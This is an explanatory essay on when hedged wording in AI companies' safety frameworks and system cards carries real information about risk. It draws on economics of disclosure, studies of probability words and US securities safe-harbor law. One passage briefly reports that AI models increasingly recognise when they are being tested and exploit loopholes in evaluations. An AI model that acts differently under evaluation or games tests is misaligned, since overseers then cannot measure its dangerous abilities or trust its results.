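# When cautionary language in frontier AI safety commitments carries real information

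## What kinds of caution do AI companies write into their safety documents?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. They publish a lot about the dangers of their models, much of it in cautious language. They write that the company "may" do something, "aims to" do it, or "cannot rule out" that a model has some dangerous ability. A caveat, broadly, is any wording that limits a claim or a promise. Some caveats contain information about the risk or about what the company will do. Others would read the same whatever the facts were, and mainly protect the company.

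### The documents

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and respond to those risks. Examples are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's stated aim is to track and prepare for new abilities that bring risks of severe harm.

Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets two for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the goal. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and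 one at Critical needs them during development.

A framework covers models in general, including future ones. A system card, which the developer publishes with a model's release, describes that model's capabilities, tests, safeguards and known problems. In a risk report, a newer and rarer document, a company makes a case for how large the severe risks from its models are. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires one every three to six months, whether or not the company has released anything. The company must explain how its models' abilities, the ways they could do harm and its safeguards relate to one another, give an overall level of risk, and say whether the benefits justify it.

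Some companies now keep a second framework for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices align with Californian and European rules, and Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for California's Senate Bill 53. Anthropic still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

### How the frameworks came about

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, a meeting of governments and companies, made publishing one close to an industry norm. Sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East, Europe and elsewhere signed the summit's pledges, according to the UK government, which published them as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Four more have joined since.

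The signers agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. That promise is firm, but the surrounding text was hedged from the start. Signers had to assess risks before and during training only "as appropriate", and they noted that their approaches "may evolve in the future", though they would explain any changes publicly.

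The deadline had some effect. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and helped originate the idea of frontier safety policies, tracks which companies have them. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed the same twelve companies in March and December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Of the other eight signers, six had published nothing, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

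There is little sign that more companies have published frameworks since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 3, 2026, adds no company to METR's twelve. The institute found no published framework at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai (the current name of Zhipu), and it told Mistral to publish a full one. Mistral and Zhipu both signed the Seoul commitments, but two years later neither had kept the promise to publish a framework. Senate Bill 53 now legally requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one.

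### Four kinds of caution

Discretionary wording leaves the company free to act or not. For example, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes the sentence "Where appropriate, we may engage relevant external actors". The company decides when engagement is appropriate, and even then it only "may" act. Google DeepMind would therefore comply with this sentence whether or not it consulted anyone.

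In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the French nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for a decision as large as pausing development.

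An uncertainty caveat is a statement that the evidence does not settle a question. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its unreleased model Astra. The caveat marked a change, because OpenAI had called earlier models High rather than Critical. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor the model's activity during training and testing. Without this context, the phrase would commit OpenAI to very little, since a few days of testing can rule out little about a new model. On September 1, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that further tests had shown that Astra met the Critical threshold. The caveat had given readers more than three weeks' notice, though one case does not show how often such caveats prove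 correct.

A risk warning is a statement that a named harm could happen. A typical example, from xAI's August 2025 framework, is that "advanced AI models could lower the barrier to entry for bad actors" who want chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons. This names a harm and a route to it, but not how likely it is or whether any xAI model already lowers the barrier. Stelling and colleagues nonetheless gave xAI credit for stating clearly which risks it covers, which seems fair, since a company that names a danger at least admits that it knows of it.

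In the remaining kind of caution, a company reserves the right to amend the document. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document" and commits to updating it continually as it learns more. The policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. METR's index, *Published company policies*, lists version 3.4 as current. Anthropic's board must approve changes, and the company must publish the new text, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect.

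An amendment clause qualifies every other promise in the document, but it is easy to miss because it sits in an introduction or near the end. A commitment to act at a given threshold lasts only as long as the version that contains it, and the pressure to revise is likely to be greatest when a model nears that threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework that same August, after Astra had neared the Critical level. The clause allows a company to tighten or loosen its rules at such a moment.

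### Promises about conduct and claims about models

Discretionary wording and amendment clauses concern what the company will do, while uncertainty caveats and risk warnings concern what is true of the model, so a reader has to check the two groups against different evidence.

A sentence about a company's conduct, however responsible it sounds, contains a promise only if some action or omission would break it. Readers can check such a promise by seeing what the company does when the occasion arises. A sentence about the model is a description that nobody can break, so readers have to judge whether it is accurate and informative by comparing it with the test results, the model's later record, and what the same company wrote about models it thought harmless.

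AI companies use words like "may" both to give themselves permission and to state a possibility, which makes the two hard to tell apart. For example, Google DeepMind writes that it "may" engage outsiders and also that, without safeguards, frontier models "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". A reader who counts hedges across a document will therefore learn little, because the count combines both uses.

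A company's admission that it cannot rule out a danger carries more weight when the company has tied a consequence to it. OpenAI's caveat about Astra was of this kind, because the company treated its failure to rule out the danger as a reason to act. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) recounts a similar case from the year before, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

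### Why companies hedge

One reason for caution is that the evidence is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than a hundred experts, finds that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. A flat statement that a model is safe would therefore mislead more than a hedged one. Companies also have to promise safeguards for models that nobody has built, against attackers whose methods will change. Google DeepMind gives this as its reason for leaving some safeguards open until a model reaches the threshold, and adds that its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science is young.

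The other reason is that a company wants freedom of action and protection from blame. Anthropic is unusually open about wanting the freedom. In its policy, it sets out what the whole industry should do at each threshold but doesn't promise to do it alone. The company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is about strategy, so Anthropic could know exactly which safeguard a model needed and still refuse to commit to it unconditionally. The Future of Life Institute is more critical. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, a pattern its reviewers called a "moving goalpost".

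Protection from blame is a harder motive to document because no company gives it as a reason, but the incentive is clear. Outsiders who can check a promise can also accuse the company of breaking it, and California's requirement that a company follow its own safety framework makes precise promises riskier than vague ones.

The SaferAI scores give a rough idea of how much of the vagueness uncertainty explains. Stelling and colleagues calculated what an imaginary company would score if it adopted the best practice found among the twelve. It would get only 39% on analyzing and evaluating risk, which fits the view that the methods do not exist yet. On governance, meaning who decides and who checks, it would get 75%, while the median real company got 20%. Banks and nuclear operators settled long ago how to appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor, so immature science does little to justify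 leaving out such details. Google DeepMind's second framework named three councils that could review its safety decisions, and its third replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". The company still knew which committees it had, so uncertainty does not explain that change. The researchers acknowledge that the scores measure only what companies put on paper, and internal practice may be better or worse.

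A single cautious sentence seldom shows whether a company is being candid about uncertainty or limiting its legal exposure. Anthropic expects to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse up to the standard it recommends, but says "we cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". Any honest security engineer would agree with that statement, and a lawyer who wanted to limit the company's exposure would ask for much the same words. To judge the motive, the reader has to consider how specific the statement is, whether it changes when the facts do, and whether the company acts on it.

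### Why securities law helps

Companies that sell shares to the public have long had the same mixed motives. They attach warnings to their forecasts partly to inform investors and partly to avoid being sued. In 1995 the US Congress passed a safe harbor rule that can protect companies from liability for a forecast if "meaningful cautionary statements" accompany it. Since then American courts have had to decide, case by case, which warnings are meaningful and which are boilerplate, standard wording that would fit almost any company and stays the same when the facts change. Finance researchers have also measured the risk disclosures in thousands of company filings to find out whether investors learn anything from them. Nobody has comparable rulings or data for AI safety documents. Applying the same tests to those documents requires some care, because an investor who relied on an empty warning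 has lost money and may be able to sue, while most of the people whom a dangerous model could harm have no contract with its developer and own none of its shares.

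## How can a reader tell whether a caveat is informative?

A caveat about risk is informative if a company is more likely to write it when the risk is high than when it is low. A true caveat can still be uninformative. For example, "We cannot rule out that this model could help an attacker" is true of almost any capable model. A company can honestly write it about all of them, so a reader who sees it in a system card learns nothing about that particular model.

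### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the definition exact. It is simplest with odds. A 10% chance that a model is dangerous means odds of 1 to 9. A reader who comes across a caveat should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the caveat if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is safe:

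odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

Suppose a company puts a general warning about misuse in 95% of its system cards for dangerous models and 95% of those for safe ones. The likelihood ratio is one, so a reader who put the chance of danger at 10% keeps that estimate after seeing the warning. A missing warning is equally uninformative, since 5% of the cards in each group lack it.

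A specific caveat might state that the model completed most steps of a named laboratory procedure in a test. If the company writes it for 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, the caveat is six times as likely to appear for a dangerous model as for a safe one. Of 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous and 900 safe, it would appear for 60 dangerous models and 90 safe ones. The caveat therefore raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 60 out of 150, or 40%. The model is still more likely to be safe, because so many more models were safe to begin with.

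That leaves 850 cards without the caveat, and 40 of those models, about 5%, are dangerous. A missing caveat is informative only if the company would probably have written one for a dangerous model. If it wrote the caveat for only 6% of dangerous models and 1% of safe ones, the ratio would still be six and the caveat would still raise the estimate to 40%, but its absence would lower the estimate only to 9.5%.

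Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, used the same ratio to define good, bad and neutral news for buyers and investors. News is neutral if it is equally probable in every state of the world, and so leaves everyone's beliefs unchanged. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore still agree about how informative a caveat is. The specific caveat above would raise an optimist's estimate from 1% to about 6% and a pessimist's from 50% to about 86%, multiplying the odds by six in both cases.

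The ratio can also fall below one. A company that tests thoroughly may find more to be unsure about, and so write more caveats, than one that barely tests. If the thorough company also builds safer models, a long list of specific caveats could be mildly reassuring to someone comparing the two. Comparisons within one company's documents are less affected by this problem because its testing varies less.

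### What a promise rules out

A reader can judge how informative a promise is by the actions it rules out. If a model has reached a capability threshold and the company must decide whether to continue training it, "We will pause" rules out continuing, while "We may pause" leaves both options open. The weaker wording might still be useful to a customer, who learns that the service could be interrupted.

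"We will consider pausing" lies in between, though much closer to "may". It rules out continuing without first thinking about a pause. A single meeting would satisfy it, and outsiders seldom learn whether the meeting took place.

Even a promise to pause can have little content, depending on the rest of the sentence. "We will pause if we judge the risk unacceptable" only forbids the company from continuing while it judges the risk unacceptable, and the company makes that judgment itself. If the sentence gives no minimum length, a pause of one afternoon would comply. A reader can apply the test by listing what a company might want to do with a model at the threshold, such as train it further, use it internally, sell it to selected customers or release it to everyone, and then crossing off whatever the sentence forbids. If nothing is crossed off, the sentence has no content as a promise.

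*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) treats sellers' claims similarly. A claim picks out a set of possible qualities, and the larger the set, the less a buyer can infer. A seller whose claim covers every possible quality has told the buyer nothing, and a developer that says "we may pause" has likewise told the reader nothing about what it will do.

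A promise with content can also be evidence of what a company intends, when breaking it would hurt the company. A company that expects to continue regardless then has a reason to avoid writing "we will pause", so a company that means it is more likely to use those words. If breaking the promise would have no consequences, either company could write it.

### Why honest caveats can disappear

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it does not directly help or harm the speaker. Such a statement can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, who knows her own ability and is talking to an employer with a demanding job and an easy one to fill. If she would enjoy the demanding job only if she were good at it, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and the employer can't easily monitor her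 work, she will want it either way. She would then claim high ability even if she lacked it, so the employer learns nothing from the claim. Likewise, if an AI company wants regulators to think its model is safe whatever the tests found, the regulators learn nothing when the company says it is safe.

Most companies probably have mixed interests, since they want to look safe but would suffer if a disaster caught everyone unprepared. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes such cases by looking for equilibria, in which neither side would gain by changing only its own behavior. In every equilibrium, the speaker in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more informative the best equilibrium is.

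A small example shows why precision is lost first. Suppose the risk is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely in advance. The company knows the number and wants readers to believe it is 10 points lower. Exact figures can't work because a company at 60 would report 50, readers would learn to add 10, and the company would respond by reporting 40.

Two broad words can work, however. If "low" covers 0 to 70 and "high" covers 70 to 100, readers will settle on the midpoints, 35 and 85. A company at exactly 70 wants readers to believe 60, which is 25 points from either midpoint, so it is indifferent between the words. Below 70 it prefers "low" and above 70 it prefers "high", so it has no reason to lie. A third word, such as "moderate", can work only if the company's bias is smaller than about 8 points, and with a bias of 25 points or more, even two words don't work.

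Vague wording can therefore be as honest as a mild conflict of interest allows, so it is not proof of deceit. "Low" covers more than twice as much of the scale as "high", so a reader learns the level of risk more precisely when a company admits, against its own interest, that the risk is high than when it offers the reassurance that the risk is low.

There is always another equilibrium, which game theorists call babbling, in which readers ignore whatever companies write, so companies write anything. Farrell and Rabin think this is absurd when the two sides' interests agree. Real people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Their article also mentions bargaining experiments in which people who could talk did better than should have been possible in theory. This suggests that some people tell the truth even when they would gain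 by lying, and some of the people who write system cards may do the same.

Readers can learn more from what companies say if they can withhold facts but can't lie about them, perhaps because someone can check. Grossman's example is a seller with a closed box that could hold anywhere from zero to 100 apples. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", buyers should assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Every seller with at least one apple therefore has a reason to speak, a result known as unravelling. Milgrom proved a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data. Buyers assume that anything he withholds is unfavorable, so he does best to disclose everything.

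By the same reasoning, if a company states only in a system card that a model is below a capability threshold, readers should suspect that it isn't far below, since a company with a wide margin would have wanted to publish it. The omission in the earlier example was good news because a warning was missing, but here it is bad news because a reassuring test result is missing.

Unravelling depends on conditions that AI documents often fail to meet. Buyers in Milgrom's main model can tell when the salesman is withholding information, but the reader of a system card often can't distinguish a test that the company hid from one it never ran. The company may also have an innocent reason for silence, since details of a dangerous capability could help an attacker. Checking claims is also expensive. Grossman considered products whose quality costs more to verify than the difference in value between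 the best and the worst, and found that buyers would judge all sellers to be identical. A seller can get around this by offering a guarantee against an event anyone can observe, such as a breakdown, rather than making claims about quality.

Length is also a problem. Milgrom also analyzed a case in which the buyer can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favorable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Most readers of a system card that runs to hundreds of pages are in this buyer's position, because they depend on the results the company puts in the summary.

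Finally, every company may issue the same warning because leaving it out would put a company at a disadvantage. Economists call this pooling. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe babbling as its cheap-talk counterpart. Readers learn nothing in either case, but pooling can happen even when every warning is true and every company would have preferred to be candid.

Suppose a company would owe $100 million if a harm occurred without a warning and nothing if it had warned, and the warning costs $10,000 in lawyers' time and lost sales. Warning saves money on average whenever the chance of harm is above 0.01%. A company whose model has a 0.1% chance of causing the harm will therefore warn, and so will one whose model has a 10% chance. The safer company can't show that it is safer by dropping the warning, because it would lose its protection from liability. If the warning cost $1 million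 instead, it would save money only above a 1% chance of harm, so only the riskier company would warn.

A caveat is more informative when the company has to give something up to make it. OpenAI's caveat about Astra came with a pause in some of its own work, something no company would want to do for every model. A company gives up almost nothing by saying in general terms that AI could be misused.

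### What readers take the words to mean

A company's sincere caveats could still fail to inform readers, because people interpret words of probability very differently. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent described discovering this at the CIA. In March 1951, US intelligence agencies judged that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which startled the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds, as he had. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the sentence, and their odds ranged between 20 to 80 and 80 to 20.

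Kent drew up a chart that tied a few phrases to numbers. "Probable", for example, meant about 75%, give or take 12 points. He wanted analysts to use "possible" only for important events to which nobody could assign odds, and always without modifiers. Used this way, the word covers everything between impossible and certain, much as "we cannot rule out" does. He warned that analysts who filled their reports with trivial "possibles" would dull their readers to the ones that mattered. AI companies face the same problem when they want to give a serious warning after years of routine ones.

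Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, collected answers from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials. Wark counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of people chose a probability within 10 percentage points of the most common answer. Among the analysts, "unlikely" met this standard, with 80% choosing a probability close to 20%. "May" also met it, at 73%, but "might" (66%), "could" (60%), "possibly" (53%) and "serious possibility" (49%) did not.

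The most common figure for "may", "might", "could" and "possibly" was 50%, which seems high for words that AI companies use so freely. This is probably partly an artifact, because Wark recorded each range as its midpoint, so an answer of 10% to 90% for "possibly" counted as 50%. Either way, a reader can't tell from the word "may" how likely a company thinks a risk is.

Defining the words helps readers only a little. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assigns probabilities to its terms, so that "very likely" means more than 90% and "very unlikely" less than 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers what probabilities they thought the authors intended in 13 sentences written in the panel's style. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70% in a sentence about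 past temperatures. Among those who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for plain "unlikely". About half of this group could look up the panel's definitions at any time, but having them available made only a small difference.

When the researchers printed the range beside each term, the median for "very unlikely" fell to 17%, still well above the panel's limit, and the share of estimates outside the official ranges fell from 53% to 41%. Budescu and colleagues also noticed that people gave "likely" a higher probability when the event was vague, such as the "most extreme" hot nights, than when it was a sea-level rise of a stated size. Other differences between the sentences could explain this, but it is a reason for caution about phrases like "severe harm", where readers may disagree about the harm as well as its probability.

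Similar results appeared outside Illinois, where the volunteers lived. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the panel's terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. In the Australian and British samples, only 26% of readings matched the panel's definitions, while about 40% matched definitions based on how people ordinarily use the words.

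The pull toward 50% weakens both an AI company's reassurances and its warnings. A reader may take "very unlikely" to mean one chance in three and "very likely" to mean much less than the company intended. The disagreement among Kent's colleagues is worse for the likelihood ratio, because the writers themselves meant different things by the same phrase. If one author uses a phrase for a 20% risk and another uses it for an 80% risk, the reader learns little from it about which risk they face.

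### Estimating the ratio from outside

One objection is that nobody outside a company knows how often it would write a given caveat about a dangerous model. Few models have been clearly dangerous, so there are few cases to count, and the company itself may not know.

The reader can still estimate the other half of the ratio, which is how often the caveat appears in harmless cases, because many system cards describe models that turned out to be fairly harmless. A caveat can appear in at most 100% of dangerous cases, so if it appears in 80% of harmless ones, the ratio is at most 1.25, and a 10% estimate that the model is dangerous can rise to no more than about 12%. If the caveat appears in only 10% of harmless cases, the ratio could be as high as ten, which would raise the estimate to 53%. Old system cards are therefore enough to show that a sentence is boilerplate, but not that it is informative,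 since a rare sentence might be just as rare for dangerous models.

If several developers with different models and test results word a caveat in nearly the same way, the caveat probably doesn't depend on the results. Finance researchers compare company filings in this way. A caveat that appears soon after a new test result, and was missing from the model cards of weaker systems, is more likely to reflect what the company found than one that has stood unchanged for years. For promises, a reader can compare two versions of a framework to see which actions the new one no longer rules out.

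These estimates will be rough, but that is often good enough. A reader who thinks a caveat is three to ten times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one should raise a 10% probability of danger to between 25% and 53%, and either figure would justify a closer look. The larger difficulty is that companies can adapt. Once investors or regulators start to treat a phrase as alarming, a company has a reason to drop it from the cards where it belongs or add it to all of them, so a ratio estimated from last year's documents may no longer hold.

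## What does the 1995 safe harbor protect, and on what conditions?

Companies also change what they write when readers can sue over it. In 1995, Congress worried that American companies were keeping quiet about their prospects because shareholders sued when a forecast proved wrong. The safe harbor it passed protects forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. It can also protect a company that gave no warning, if the shareholders can't prove that an executive knew the forecast was false.

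### Why Congress wanted to protect forecasts

If a company forecasts 10% growth but achieves 4%, and its share price falls by a fifth, shareholders who bought after the forecast may sue, claiming that it misled them. They would usually rely on Rule 10b-5, the main antifraud rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. They must show that the company meant to deceive them, though appeals courts also accept recklessness. An honest company should win, but it may first have to hand over internal documents and let the shareholders' lawyers question its executives, which costs more than making no forecast.

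The negotiators who settled the final text of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act wrote that this fear had "muzzled corporate management". Horwich (2010), in *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements*, quotes some of their evidence. In one study, over two-thirds of venture capital firms hesitated to discuss their results publicly for fear of being sued. Another complaint was that lawyers scrubbed company filings until they were "as milquetoast as possible". This was fairly thin support for a major change in the law. A Senate staff report did not clearly establish whether private suits reduced or improved disclosure, since the threat of a suit also gives companies a reason to be honest.

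The SEC had already tried a safe harbor of its own. Until the early 1970s it generally kept forecasts out of company filings because it considered them inherently misleading. In 1979 it adopted Rule 175, which protected forecasts that a company made in good faith and on a reasonable basis. But a judge could not tell whether a forecast met those conditions without examining the facts, which meant the same expensive litigation, and companies seldom invoked the rule.

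Judges had meanwhile developed a defense called the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. A leading example is *In Re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* (1993), in which Judge Becker wrote for the Third Circuit, one of the regional federal appeals courts. In November 1988, Donald Trump's companies offered $675 million of bonds to buy, finish and open the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The bonds paid 14% interest when good corporate bonds paid 9%. In the prospectus, the document that describes an investment to buyers, the companies said they believed the casino would earn enough to cover all the interest and principal. Bondholders sued after learning that the companies planned to file for bankruptcy. They alleged that nobody had honestly or reasonably held that belief about the casino's earnings.

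The court upheld the dismissal of the suit without deciding whether the allegation was true. The prospectus had warned that the unfinished casino had no earnings history, that nobody had run one so large in Atlantic City, and that the city already had twelve others. It had also warned that the first interest payment due from the casino's own earnings would fall before the busy summer season. Becker concluded that no reasonable investor could have thought the bonds anything but risky, so the optimistic sentence was legally immaterial, meaning that it could not have influenced a decision to buy. He added that a "vague or blanket (boilerplate) disclaimer" would ordinarily be inadequate, and that warnings had to address the particular forecast in dispute.

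The Eleventh Circuit adopted this reasoning in *Saltzberg v. TM Sterling/Austin Associates, Ltd.* in February 1995. Ten months later, Congress enacted a version of it over a presidential veto.

The safe harbor seems to have had only a small effect on forecasting. Horwich cites a 1998 article by David Levine and Adam Pritchard, who reported at most a modest increase in forward-looking disclosure after the Act. He also cites a later study that found companies had become less likely to be sued over earnings warnings. The safe harbor apparently did more to protect companies that made forward-looking statements than to persuade others to make them, although recessions and other factors also affect companies' willingness to publish forecasts.

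### Who and what the statute covers

The rule is section 78u-5 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. It covers a company only if the company was already required to file regular reports with the SEC when it made the statement, as companies with publicly traded shares are. It also covers directors, officers and employees who speak for the company, outside reviewers it hires, and underwriters (the banks that sell its securities) when they rely on information from the company. The Securities Act of 1933, which governs the sale of new securities, has a nearly identical section for suits under that law, *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*.

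A forward-looking statement can be a projection of revenue, profit or another financial figure. It can also state management's "plans and objectives" for future operations, including plans for products and services, or the assumptions behind a forecast or plan. AI safety commitments resemble these plans. "We will pause training if the model reaches the threshold" is a plan for future operations, just as "we will open a factory next year" is.

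*The Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements after Twenty Years* (Rosen and Carey, 2016), a guide for lawyers who defend companies, explains that a statement is forward-looking if only later events could show it to be true or false, whatever its tense. One appeals court applied this test to a company's claim that the challenges of a difficult period "are now behind us". The court treated the claim as forward-looking, despite its present tense, because nobody could yet know whether the worst was over. Another court held that a company's description of its sales as "still going strong" included a claim about current sales, which the safe harbor did not protect.

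By the same test, "we expect our next model to stay below the Critical threshold" is forward-looking, while "we cannot rule out that this model has reached it" describes the evidence the company has now. Most of a system card is about a model that already exists, so most of its claims would fall outside the safe harbor even if the statute otherwise applied.

### Three routes to protection

A company that uses the cautionary-statement route must identify its statement as forward-looking and provide "meaningful cautionary statements identifying important factors" that could make the results differ materially from the forecast. For example, a carmaker that forecasts sales of 100,000 vehicles might label the figure as a forecast and warn that production depends on one battery supplier whose contract ends in June. Courts have debated at length how specific such a warning must be.

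The warning doesn't have to be next to the forecast. Courts have often let companies refer readers to warnings in another document, particularly an SEC filing. For spoken forecasts, such as those on a call with investors, the statute requires the speaker to state that the forecast is forward-looking and that actual results might differ materially, and to direct listeners to a readily available document that contains the full warnings. Someone on the call may therefore hear only a standard formula, with any informative warnings left to the document.

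The immateriality route protects a statement that a reasonable investor would not consider important. Shareholders already can't win a fraud suit over an immaterial statement, but Horwich explains that Congress wanted to make clear that a forecast can be immaterial for reasons other than the warnings around it. His example is puffery, praise so vague that no sensible investor relies on it. One appeals court described such a prediction as "so banal and ubiquitous" that it could not mislead anyone. "We expect to remain a leader in responsible AI" would probably qualify. The law protects such a sentence because it gives investors no information, so the protection is a poor reason to trust it.

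The actual-knowledge route requires no warning. The shareholders have to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. If the statement came from a company, they have to prove this about an executive officer who made or approved it. Recklessness is not enough, although it usually is under Rule 10b-5. If the carmaker's chief executive approved the forecast of 100,000 without reading an internal estimate of 60,000, the company would probably escape liability, however careless that was.

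The statute also addresses the weakness that made Rule 175 of so little use. A company can raise the safe harbor at the start of a case, and the judge must then consider the warnings the company cites, even if the shareholders left them out of their complaint. If the company instead uses the safe harbor to seek judgment without a trial, the judge must halt most demands for internal documents until the request is decided.

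The section creates no duty to update a forecast. If the battery supplier went bankrupt a month later, the safe harbor would not require the carmaker to correct its figure, though some other rule might. So a reader can't assume from a company's silence that an old forecast still holds.

### What the statute excludes

Some statements get no protection even when the company has warned investors well. The statute excludes forecasts in financial statements that follow standard accounting rules, forecasts by issuers of penny stock, and forecasts that accompany certain transactions, such as a tender offer, in which a bidder offers to buy shares directly from shareholders. It also excludes a company's forecasts about its business if, in the previous three years, the company was convicted of certain crimes or a government action led to an order against it under the antifraud laws.

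The safe harbor excludes forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering, in which a company first sells shares to the public. This is the exclusion that matters most for AI companies, and it applies to Anthropic's forecasts. A company can still argue that its prospectus bespeaks caution, because the older doctrine survives alongside the statute. Horwich cites a 2003 case in which a California court judged a company's offering prospectus under the doctrine and its later forecasts under the statute. The Trump companies would probably still have to rely on the doctrine today, because the statute also excludes offerings related to a partnership's operations, and a partnership was behind the Taj Mahal.

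The SEC could lift any of these exclusions by rule, and it is trying to make going public easier. In May 2026 it proposed to let newly public companies sell further shares sooner and with less paperwork, and its chair, Paul Atkins, asked for ideas on modernizing initial offerings. None of the changes described in *The Bold and the Creative (Part II)* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cravath, would extend the safe harbor to initial offerings. *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos.* (Corso, 2026) reported that Atkins had also raised the idea of a different safe harbor, for companies that fail to report how highly publicized events affected their business.

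### Can good warnings protect a forecast the company knows is false?

Suppose the carmaker's chief executive has read the internal estimate, believes it, and publishes the forecast of 100,000 anyway. The company adds detailed and accurate warnings about its battery supplier, a new competitor and the end of a government subsidy. Because the executive knew the forecast was false, the company cannot rely on a lack of actual knowledge. Whether the warnings alone protect it depends on how a court reads the word "or" between the statute's two grounds for protection.

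The statute joins the three routes with "or", so on a plain reading a company needs only one of them. Horwich defends this reading, and the negotiators' report supports him. The negotiators wrote that courts considering the warnings "should not examine the state of mind" of the speaker. Rosen and Carey add an argument from the statute's structure. A company already wins if the shareholders fail to prove actual knowledge. If the other two routes also required that failure, they would never help anyone, because every company that met the requirement would already have won.

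The legislative history supports the same reading. The Senate voted 50 to 48 to set aside an amendment that would have removed protection from any forecast the speaker actually knew to be false. The bill the Senate passed still excluded statements made with the purpose and actual intent of misleading investors, but the final text put no such limit on the cautionary-statement route. Senator Sarbanes, who led the opposition, warned that "fraud artists" could shield themselves with general cautions. Senator D'Amato replied that the safe harbor "does not give a license to lie", because the actual-knowledge route would not protect a known falsehood. He was right about that route, but he did not answer Sarbanes, who was objecting to the protection that cautionary statements would give.

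Most appeals courts that have considered the question accept the plain reading. Rosen and Carey count the Second, Sixth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits, and think the First and Third would probably agree. The Fifth Circuit has contradicted itself. In 2004 it treated the warnings and the speaker's knowledge as independent, but in 2009 it held that the safe harbor was available "only if" the shareholders failed to show knowledge. Some trial judges in that circuit follow the 2004 decision because an earlier ruling binds them until the full court overturns it.

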